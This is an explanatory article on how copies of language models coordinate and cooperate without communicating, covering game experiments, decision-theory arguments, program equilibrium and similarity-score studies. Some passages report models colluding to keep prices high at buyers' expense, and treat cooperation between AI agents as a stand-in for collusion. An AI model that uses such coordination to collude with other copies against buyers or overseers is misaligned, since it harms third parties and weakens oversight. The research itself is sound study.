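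Yuan and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked each copy to predict its partner's choice and respond to it. The predictions were correct more than 90% of the time when the copies had to choose the same ball, which they could have done without predicting, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different balls.

The researchers' own prompt asks each copy to work out whether a target needs one agent or several, plan the division of labour for the whole team and take the part that belongs to its role. In a benchmark covering both versions and mixtures of the two, this prompt raised the success rate to 99.6%, from 71.1% for the prediction prompt with the same information. The copies were as alike as before, but their similarity now helped them agree on a plan. The researchers wrote this method into the prompt, so the copies did not find it on their own.

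A position can serve the same purpose as a role. Aharon and colleagues used a board game in which two players at different positions each decide which of them should get each disk. If they disagree about a disk, both are penalised. They can avoid this by giving each disk to the nearer player. When GPT-oss-120B played against students' recorded choices, it did about as well as a program that always followed this rule.

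### Copies measured against the Nash equilibrium

Success at a simple task like naming a city may not carry over to games with more complicated payoffs. Sinishaw and colleagues used a range of one-shot games to test two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and eleven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In the two-player games, each copy saw a payoff table with two to ten options and returned a probability for each option.

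The researchers scored the players' joint payoff on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and −1 is the worst joint outcome. For example, in one kind of game both players want to match, but one prefers option A and the other option B. If both choose A, they receive 3 and 2, for a total of 5, which scores 1. In the equilibrium where they randomise, each receives 1.2 on average, for a total of 2.4, which scores 0.

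Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The open-weight models were less consistent and generally did best in games that reward matching. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt, where joint cooperation gives the largest reward but a safer option guarantees a smaller one. When the game rewarded different choices, several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. Neither the number of options nor the size of the open-weight models explained much of the variation.

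Scores from different types of game are not directly comparable, because the scale favours games that reward different choices. Suppose there are ten options, every successful outcome earns the same reward, and each copy settles on one option at random. In a differing game, the copies score 1 for succeeding 90% of the time and −1 for failing 10% of the time, so they average 0.8 without coordinating. In a matching game, the same behaviour averages −0.8. A high score in a matching game is therefore good evidence of a shared focal point, but a moderately high score in a differing game could be due to chance.

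In a game that rewards copies for choosing differently, random choice would average at least 0 with any number of options, so copies of models that scored below −0.5 chose the same option much more often than chance.

GPT-5.6 Luna's score of at least 0.86 in the differing game needs another explanation. If all successful outcomes are worth the same, two players with nothing to distinguish them can average at most 0.57 over games with two to ten options. There must have been some difference between the copies. The experimenters ran them as Player 1 and Player 2, and if the prompts showed these numbers, a capable model could have used them to choose different options.

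Team games were harder. Each team had two or three copies, and the payoffs depended on how many members of each team chose each option. With two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored above the Nash benchmark in most types of game. In the game that pays both teams more when they divide their choices in similar proportions, both models scored 0.13, and eight of the other nine models scored below the benchmark.

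Adding a third option brought nearly every score below zero. Gemma 4 e4B fell from 0.13 to −0.12 in the game just described. No model kept a clear advantage except in the type of game that rewards both teams if each reaches a target number of members choosing an option. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the copies had too many combinations to consider. A team of three can split between two options in four ways, but among three options in ten. The researchers left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so the drop may be limited to small models.

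### Does it help to know that the partner is a copy?

Sinishaw and colleagues interpret their two-player results as a sign that models can partly exploit the knowledge that they share an identity, which they connect with superrationality. But their experiment can't test this interpretation, because every condition included the statement that the other players were running the same model. The gains could equally come from shared habits, or from reasoning about what any sensible player would do.

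Two other experiments did vary this information, and neither found much benefit. Ballestero and colleagues replaced "another LLM" with "another person, who is using an identical copy of you". Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and fell by 2.0 points when differing was rewarded. Both changes were statistically significant improvements, but they were small compared with the effect of the reward itself. The models' reasoning changed much more. They often mentioned the copy, and they wrote more about focal points when matching was rewarded and more about randomising when differing was rewarded. The wording puts a person between the two copies, which makes it a slightly awkward test, and a plainer statement might have had a larger effect.

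In the other experiment, the information made the models play worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. They share all gains and losses. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by turning on a light, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

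"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" would work equally well if the players had agreed on one of them. Without an agreement, Bob has a 50% chance of guessing correctly and scores zero on average. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points (10 − 5), so it is the sensible choice with an unfamiliar partner. Copies could do better if the model always defaulted to the same convention, because each could then rely on the other to use it.

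When the prompt did not identify the partner as a copy, GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75% of the time. This fell to about 5% when the prompt said the partner was an identical instance of the same model. GPT-5.2 then turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. For two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, the rate of removing the wall when they saw a dog fell from more than 95% to around 50%. The models apparently became more confident that they shared a convention with their partner, but no more consistent about what that convention was.

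Copies with the same weights don't necessarily share a convention, especially when they have different roles in a game. Hayler and colleagues tested copies of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast in nine simple games, and both models failed often in seven of them. Gemini 3 Pro was more consistent in Cat & Dog, where it regularly used "light on" to mean a cat, so its copies could understand each other.

### Partners that are not copies

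A convention that works between copies can fail with a different partner. Gemini 3 Pro's habit led to mistakes when it played with GPT-5.2. In one game, Gemini reasoned that "light on" would usually stand for the first option, the cat, but GPT-5.2 decided that a light was a kind of warning and guessed dog. Each treated its own reading as the natural one. Some models also behaved differently after small changes to the description, when Hayler and colleagues changed the signals from "on" and "off" to red and blue or translated the rules into German.

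Adding a shared principle to the prompt partly solved the problem. Under this principle, agents should avoid any convention that they could replace with an equivalent one, and any assignment of roles that they could just as well reverse. This made failures less common in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but it also made the agents too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention during play.

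Playing with an unfamiliar partner doesn't always lower performance much. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models in Hanabi, a card game where players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited clues. Mixed groups scored between what the weaker and stronger models scored with copies of themselves, as one would expect if skill mattered more than having an identical partner. But Hanabi has many turns, so players can learn from their partners' moves.

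The latest models do much better when they can prepare. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), each model wrote a program to play a cooperative game, tested it against copies of itself and revised it for up to two hours. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs. The runs had differently worded prompts and shared no files or history, so two runs of one model were copies that had not communicated.

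One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which players prepare and deliver food together. In one kitchen, agents trained by conventional self-play scored 172 with their training partner but only 36 with a partner from another run. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with themselves and 196 with programs from its other runs. Programs written by different models also worked well together, and the best mixed pairing was generally Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra.

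Unlike copies in a one-shot game, these programs had separate roles assigned by the game and could watch their partner and adapt. Repeated testing also seems to have been essential for consistently good results. In the simpler setting where a model chooses its moves directly, newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in Cat & Dog far less often than GPT-5.2.

The result also depended on the goal Chirra and colleagues gave the models. More capable models produced more compatible programs when asked to write programs that would work with independently written partners. When asked only for the highest score with a copy of the same program, more capable models scored higher, but their scores fell more when their programs were paired with a program from another run.

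## Why might a rational agent cooperate with its copy?

In a matching game, a copy that can predict its partner's choice knows to make the same one, but in the prisoner's dilemma a prediction gives it no reason to cooperate. Any selfish reason to cooperate with another copy must therefore come from their similarity. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether similarity can be such a reason.

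### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two copies of a model receive the same prompt, cannot exchange messages and know that they are copies. They play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each player gets 1 point for defecting, plus 2 points if the other player cooperates. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed a similar case with human twins in 1969.

The argument for defecting is that the other copy will either cooperate or defect, and nothing this copy does can change which. Defecting earns 1 point more in either case, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. Because the argument doesn't depend on how likely the other copy is to cooperate, it seems to hold however similar the two copies are.

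The argument for cooperating is that the two copies will almost certainly make the same choice. Realistically, either both cooperate and get 2 points each, or both defect and get 1 point each, so a copy that cooperates can expect the better outcome.

### Hofstadter's superrational players

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried the problem on twenty friends in 1983, as he recounts in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), a collection of magazine columns. Each friend chose once, without consulting anyone, and that choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. If both friends in a pair cooperated, each earned $3, and if both defected, each earned $1. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each friend would get $57 in total if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

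Hofstadter compared reasoning about the dilemma to doing arithmetic. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the United States will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither has influenced the other. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, all rational players will likewise reach the same answer. They will either all cooperate and get $57 each or all defect and get $19 each, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and count on the others to do so too.

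Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. At least three of the six had other reasons: one tossed a coin, one didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector, and one felt better about cooperating.

I think the last step is the weak point. Even if rational players all reach the same answer, that answer could be "defect". Someone who accepts the dominance argument can agree that every rational player will accept it too, and conclude that they will all get $19. Hofstadter avoids this conclusion by comparing a world where everyone cooperates with one where everyone defects, as if a player could choose between them by reasoning. The two sides disagree about whether a player may reason this way.

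Superrational players can make different choices if they share a rule for choosing at random. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can each send a telegram, and if exactly one person does, that person wins a billion dollars. The best shared rule is for each to send with probability 1/20, which produces exactly one sender about 38% of the time. Copies face the same limit when they have to act differently and nothing distinguishes them.

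Similarity can also make agents doubt that the others will cooperate. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf imagined twenty people who each have a button. Pressing it earns $100 for certain. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining seems the obvious choice, but a player who wavers slightly may realise that the others, being similar, are probably wavering too. Pressing becomes the better bet once each of the others has more than about an 11% chance of pressing. Copies that reason alike could talk themselves out of cooperating in the same way.

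### Evidence and influence

The two arguments correspond to two theories of rational choice. Under both, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, but they differ in the probabilities used to calculate it. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes the action. Causal decision theory holds fixed the probability of anything the action cannot influence.

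In the twin game, suppose a copy thinks the other will cooperate with probability *q*. On the causal theory, *q* is the same whichever action the copy considers. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*q* and defecting 2*q* + 1, so defecting is always better by 1 point.

On the evidential theory, let *q*₁ be the probability that the other copy cooperates given that this one does, and *q*₂ the probability that it cooperates given that this one defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*q*₁ and defecting has one of 2*q*₂ + 1, so cooperating is better if *q*₁ − *q*₂ is more than 1/2, as it is for perfect twins, where the difference is 1.

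A high agreement rate is therefore not enough to justify cooperating, even for an evidential theorist. Suppose a copy knows that its model defects 90% of the time and that each copy draws its answer separately. Two copies agree 82% of the time, but *q*₁ and *q*₂ are both 10%, so the copy should defect. Now suppose the copy thinks it equally likely that its model cooperates 90% of the time or defects 90% of the time. If it treats its own choice as one more draw from the model, *q*₁ is 82% and *q*₂ is 18%. The difference is 0.64, and the evidential theory favours cooperating.

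Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's friends, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected. He had treated his inclinations, but not his final decision, as evidence about what the others would do. An evidential decision theorist could defend him because, once he knew how inclined people like him were to cooperate, his own choice may have given him little further evidence about theirs.

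Evidential decision theory favours cooperating if the players are likely enough to choose alike, and how likely they must be depends on the payoffs. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) uses a version in which defecting earns a player $1,000 and cooperating gives the other player $1 million. With these payoffs, the theory favours cooperating if a player expects the other to make the same choice more than 50.05% of the time, averaged over the case where the player cooperates and the case where the player defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 75%.

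Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the person to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. One way to predict a person's choice is to see what a replica of them does, and another prisoner in the same position is a replica of a sort. Leaving the $1,000 corresponds to cooperating. Lewis would have taken the $1,000, and would have defected however alike the prisoners were.

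### Is correlation enough?

The best reply in favour of defecting is that a choice should produce good results rather than just be evidence of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as the difference between efficacious acts and auspicious ones. A copy that cooperates gains evidence that the other will too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate, and it gives up a point by cooperating.

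One objection to defecting is that pairs of cooperating twins get 2 points each and pairs of defecting twins get 1. People who leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem also tend to end up richer. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that those who take both boxes never had a choice between taking the million and leaving it, because it was either already there or it wasn't. Similarly, if a copy's twin defects, the copy can get 1 point by defecting or 0 by cooperating, but it can't get 2.

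In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie argued that a person can ensure something without causing it. He imagined a perfectly symmetrical universe in which everyone has a mirror-image double. If I throw a stone at a bird, my double throws one too. I don't cause the second throw, but if I want the second bird dead, I only need to throw my own stone. Leslie called this "quasi-causation" and argued that it is as good as causation for getting things done.

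Leslie also argued that the dominance argument is unreliable whenever the two players' choices are connected. Suppose the other player is an actor who watches you and nearly always copies your choice. The actor might slip, and you do better by defecting whichever choice the actor makes. Yet defecting would be a mistake, because your choice largely determines the actor's. Leslie held that similarity connects choices as effectively as imitation does. A causal decision theorist will agree about the actor but reject the comparison, because the actor, unlike a copy, responds to what you do.

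Another argument for cooperation starts from the fact that two copies of a model run the same decision procedure. A copy might therefore think of itself as determining what that procedure returns wherever it runs. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* develops this idea. It keeps the causal diagrams used in causal decision theory but adds the shared computation as a common cause of both copies' actions. The agent then considers what would happen if that computation gave a different result. Two copies that reason this way cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

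Yudkowsky's theory doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. In Solomon's Problem, a hidden trait makes people more likely both to take some action and to suffer a misfortune. Avoiding the action would be evidence against having the trait but wouldn't change it, so the theory, like causal decision theory, recommends taking the action. Likewise, if two copies of a language model both choose the first option on a list out of habit, their answers match for a reason unrelated to their reasoning about each other. I think the "same procedure" argument is strong only if the copies' shared reasoning produces the choice. Differences in context and separate random draws also weaken it.

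Even for exact copies, it is hard to say precisely what would be true if their decision were different. If a fixed procedure with a fixed input in fact returns "defect", it is impossible for it to return "cooperate", much as it is impossible for 507 divided by 13 to be 49. A schoolchild who has not finished that division can still sensibly expect others to get the same answer as she does, whatever it is.

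The evidential theory avoids that question because it needs only conditional probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts this as an advantage, since it considers probabilistic independence much better understood than causal independence. But this doesn't answer the charge that the evidential theory mistakes good news for good results.

### Programs that read each other

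Game theorists found a way to get cooperation without settling this dispute. In the game studied in *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that chooses an action for them, and the programs can read each other's code. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could gain by submitting a different one.

Suppose two players each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and both submit one that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets a payoff of 2. If one player submits a program with different text, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch.

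Tennenholtz proved more generally that, in any game, a program equilibrium can achieve any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to keep its payoff low. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1 point. Results of this kind, called folk theorems, establish that a good outcome can be stable, but not that players will reach it, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

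The exact-match program is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that avoid this problem by looking for a mathematical proof about what the other program will do. They can cooperate with programs whose code is different, and they never cooperate with one that defects.

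A simple program of this type cooperates if it can find a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When it plays against a copy of itself, each program's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. If there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, making the statement "both programs cooperate" true. Löb's theorem says that a formal system able to prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and the programs find it and cooperate. Critch's version of the theorem covers programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

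Program equilibrium applies to programs that read each other's code, but copies of a language model usually cannot inspect each other's weights or contexts. When programs can read each other's code, switching to a program that defects causes the other program to defect, so even a causal decision theorist can accept the equilibrium. If a copy that cannot be inspected switches to defecting, the other copy cannot detect the change and respond to it. Program equilibrium therefore doesn't show that such a copy should cooperate.

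A company that writes one prompt for both copies influences both choices, so under causal decision theory it should write a prompt that makes them cooperate, assuming it wants both to score well. The philosophical problem arises for a single copy that has already started its run and is deciding what to do.

There are many cases between full access to code and no information at all. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), each program receives a set of probabilities for which program its opponent might be. If these probabilities are the same whatever the opponent submits, the game is equivalent to the ordinary one. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information raised the level of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain, and it also led to more cooperation in a simulation where successful programs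 spread. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation to represent collusion between AI agents, so they see limits on what agents know about each other as a possible safeguard.

### Cooperating on a measure of difference

A single number may be enough information for an agent to cooperate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied a game in which two people or companies, the principals, each submit a policy to play for them. Before acting, each policy receives only one piece of information about its opponent, a number that measures how different the two policies are.

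In the simplest example, each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the reported difference between the two policies is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and both policies always cooperate.

Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 points each, mutual defection is worth 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. One principal tries to gain by lowering its threshold from 1 to 0.75. This creates a gap of 0.25 between the two policies, so its own policy cooperates only half the time. The other policy also responds to the gap, and its cooperation falls to 75%. On average, the principal gains half a point from defecting more but loses three quarters of a point because the other cooperates less, so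 its expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.75.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum is an equilibrium under some measure of difference, so a single number can support the same range of outcomes as full access to code. The measure needs only two values. It is 0 if both principals submitted the intended policies and 1 otherwise, and the policies play their agreed parts at 0 and punish at 1.

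The theorem assumes that the signal is credible and that someone has chosen a measure of difference to suit the outcome. That measure may have little to do with similarity in the ordinary sense. For example, the theorem allows an equilibrium of the game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. The measure used in the proof assigns no difference to these two policies, but some difference to two exact copies of one of them.

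Oesterheld and colleagues therefore added more natural conditions. The measure must treat both players alike and be lowest for copies, and a high value must reveal little about a policy except that it differs from the other player's. They also limited the result to symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff.

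Stable cooperation can still be hard to find. When the researchers trained small neural networks against each other in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, all 26 runs ended in roughly mutual defection. They then added an earlier stage, in which each network learned to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents before being trained against the other network. With this change, the networks reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of 28 runs. Their average payoff was −2.77, on a scale where mutual defection gives −5 and full cooperation −1.

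### An equilibrium for similar agents

Kundu and colleagues build similarity between players into the definition of equilibrium. In their similarity equilibrium, all players start with the same strategy, and a player considering a change expects each other player to make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise to keep the original strategy. The shared strategy is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain from any change under that assumption. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, a player considering a change assumes that all the others keep their strategies.

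If *b* is 0, this is the Nash equilibrium. If *b* is 1, whenever one player changes strategy, the others do too, so the players must already be using the shared strategy that is best for them. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the calculation for values of *b* between 0 and 1 is short.

| Both players now | Payoff for staying | Expected payoff for switching | Switching pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1 | 2*b* | *b* is above 1/2 |
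| Cooperate | 2 | 3 − 2*b* | *b* is below 1/2 |

A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation gets 2 if the other also switches and 0 if it doesn't. If the other also switches with probability *b*, the average is 2*b*, compared with 1 for continuing to defect. A player who leaves mutual cooperation gets 1 if the other also defects and 3 if it doesn't, which averages 3 − 2*b*, compared with 2 for continuing to cooperate. Cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2, and defection is the only one when *b* is below 1/2. If mutual cooperation were worth 5 and a lone defector got 6, with the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold would fall to 1/5.

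The number *b* corresponds to *q*₁ − *q*₂ in the evidential calculation, the amount by which one copy's cooperation raises the probability of the other's, so both calculations give 1/2. It is not an agreement rate. A copy told that its partner is "60% similar" has to decide whether the figure means *b* or something else. If it means that the two agree 60% of the time, it falls short of the 75% needed on average.

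Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal decision theorist would reject the concept because it lets a player count on changes the player does not cause. They offer it mainly as a description of how language models reason when given a similarity score, and they tested this description in experiments. They leave open whether an ideal agent should reason that way.

Their general guarantee weakens as the number of players grows. In any similarity equilibrium, a player's payoff is at most *R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) below what the best shared strategy would give, where *n* is the number of players, *R* is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game, and *b*ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the other players join a change. When *b* is 0.9, this bound is 10% of *R* for two players, 19% for three and 61% for ten.

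This is a worst case, and some games need a lower *b*. In a public goods game, each player can contribute one unit to a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally among everyone. The value of *b* needed for everyone to contribute is 1/2 with three players and about 0.63 with ten, and it never goes above 2/3. The general guarantee also assumes that the others join independently. Copies with the same weights might instead all join or all decline, and then the chance that everyone joins would not shrink as the group grew.

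For intermediate values of *b*, there may be no equilibrium. In the pricing game from the first section, with prices from 2 to 5, a seller that undercuts the other earns its own price plus 2, while the other earns that lower price minus 2. Suppose *b* is 0.45. If both charge 2, a seller expects to earn 0.45 × 5, or 2.25, by raising its price to 5, which is better than 2. But if both charge 5, a seller expects to earn (0.45 × 4) + (0.55 × 6), or 5.1, by cutting its price to 4, which is better than 5. Undercutting also raises a seller's expected earnings when both charge 4 or 3, so no shared price is an equilibrium. Choosing prices at random doesn't produce one either.

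This gap runs from *b* = 2/5 to *b* = 1/2. Above 2/3, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 5, the worst price for the buyer. Other games have wider gaps. Kundu and colleagues construct one, resembling rock-paper-scissors, that has no similarity equilibrium for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1. Agents that were 99% similar would therefore have no stable strategy in that game, although exact copies would.

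## Do models cooperate more when told the other player is like them?

Most current models cooperate more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if the prompt reports a high similarity score between the players. Without such a score, they usually defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas (games in which private gain conflicts with joint gain), whether or not they reason before answering. Kundu and colleagues then added similarity scores, partly to test whether models reason as the group's similarity equilibrium describes.

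### Nine models and a similarity score

The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, listed the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and called the two actions A0 and A1, with no story about prisoners. After the words "Here is the twist", they told the model that the other agent's decision-making was *X*% similar to its own, meaning how similarly the two reasoned when facing the same strategic problem. Both agents saw this score, and each was still trying to maximise its own points. The researchers varied the score from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. At each score, a model answered ten times, each time giving a probability for each action.

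| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| GPT-4o | A mixture at every score, rising slowly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls back to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |

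The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Ten answers are enough to show these large differences but not to measure any one rate precisely. If each answer were a plain yes or no, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A model that cooperated a quarter of the time would defect ten times in a row in about one test out of eighteen. Claude's fall from 70% to zero is unlikely to be due to chance, and so is GPT 5.4 mini's pattern, which holds across eleven scores. But the exact score at which a model switches is uncertain. The results also turned out to depend a good deal on the prompt's wording, and collecting more answers to the same prompt wouldn't measure that effect.

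### How the models used the number

Most models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then the better choice at scores above 50%, as in the similarity equilibrium.

A few answers assumed instead that a player who didn't make the same choice would make the opposite one. Claude Haiku 4.5 assumed this in one answer, at a score of 80%. Cooperating was then worth 1.6 points on average, and defecting was worth 1.4, which includes the times a defector meets a cooperator and gets 3. Under this assumption, the threshold is 75%.

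GPT 5.4 mini treated similarity as a reason to defect. In one answer at 100% similarity, it reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, that the other player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. Claude gave the same argument at 100%, which may explain why its cooperation fell sharply at the highest similarity scores. This reasoning is also an objection to Hofstadter's argument.

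The best evidence that some models calculate whether to cooperate, rather than just react to the word "similar", comes from changing the payoffs. Making each player's cooperation worth more to the other lowers the threshold from 50% to 20% in one version and 10% in another. Under these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the similarity score reached 10–30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it changed the models' behaviour little. Gemini also switched to cooperating more abruptly when it reasoned at greater length, as expected if it was calculating.

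Kundu and colleagues used a separate model to check the players' written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent for every model, while maximising the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers.

Similarity had a weaker effect with more players. In the three-player public goods game from the previous section, only Gemini cooperated at high rates, at similarity scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. The researchers note that if the other two players each join with probability 50%, both join only 25% of the time. But a contributor needs only one other player to join to break even, so the threshold in this game is still 50%. The payoffs alone therefore don't explain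 the drop, and the models may have found the larger game harder to analyse.

In the pricing game, Gemini and DeepSeek behaved much as they had in the prisoner's dilemma. They tended to keep the price up at the buyer's expense when the similarity score was high, though DeepSeek mostly undercut at 100%. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like the other to swerve. Gemma swerved every time at most scores but never at 0%. The reason given for driving straight on at 0% was that a completely different player would do the opposite, so it was safe.

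### Scores with nothing behind them

The models rarely questioned the similarity score they used in their calculations. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that someone had computed a score but that it was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues also replaced similarity scores with equivalent difference scores, such as "30% different" for "70% similar". Gemma now cooperated only at 0% different, and Claude always defected. The behaviour of Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini hardly changed.

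In another version, the researchers named the test that had supposedly produced the score. Some tests were clearly relevant, such as one on how each model plays this game, while another asked about career interests, including driving a bus. The models cooperated at much the same rates whichever test was named, even though the prompt urged them to think hard about the test's importance. Claude's odd pattern also disappeared. Its cooperation rose steadily with the score and was generally high at scores of 60% and above.

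In two of the tests, an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score was the share of results that matched, so it was pure noise. Gemini and Claude responded to these scores much as they did to the others. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified them as meaningless, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made a similar mistake and were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

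### Scores based on behaviour

To see how similarity scores might work in practice, the researchers asked five of the models 150 questions from each of four tests and scored each pair of models by how often their answers agreed. The models then played the prisoner's dilemma with these scores. An average payoff of 1.7 achieves 70% of the possible gain over mutual defection.

| Source of the similarity score | Share of the possible gain recovered |
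|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% |
| Personality questions | 71% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% |
| Expert-level academic questions | 2% |

With these payoffs, the share recovered equals the models' cooperation rate. GPT 5.4 mini was one of the five models, and if it defected throughout, as it had before, the group could recover at most 80%. The moral and personality scores therefore came close to that maximum.

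These similarity scores can still be poor guides to whether a model will cooperate, because they depend on the questions asked. Models often agree about moral dilemmas and rarely about the hardest academic questions, so the first test gives high scores and the second low ones, regardless of how relevant either is to cooperation. GPT 5.4 mini was at least 62% similar to every other model on the moral questions, but any model that cooperated with it on that basis would probably have got nothing. When models scored their own similarity by reading each other's answers, the share recovered ranged from 40% to 80%, although models tend to overrate how much others resemble them.

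Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives comparable figures for other ways of promoting cooperation. Models recovered about 7% of the gain with no help, 59% when they played repeatedly, 70% when they could delegate the choice to a mediator and 80% when they could sign contracts. Those figures are averages over four dilemmas, while the similarity figures come only from the prisoner's dilemma. Given the models' results with three players, the comparison probably overstates how well similarity works relative to the other methods.

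### Models told they are facing themselves

Telling a model that the other player is the same model is more natural than giving it a percentage, but the effect is much less predictable. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points a round and could contribute any number of them to a pool, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. If both players contributed everything, each got 16 points a round, and if neither contributed, each got 10. In a single round, though, a player does better by contributing nothing, because it gets back only 0.8 points for each point it puts in.

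GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against a Qwen3 model. In half the games, the prompt called the opponent "another AI agent", and in the other half it falsely named the player's own model as the opponent. The researchers also told some players to prioritise collective welfare and others to maximise their own payoff. For pairs given the same instruction, the table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when told it was playing against itself.

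| | Collective, first wording | Selfish, first wording | Collective, second wording | Selfish, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

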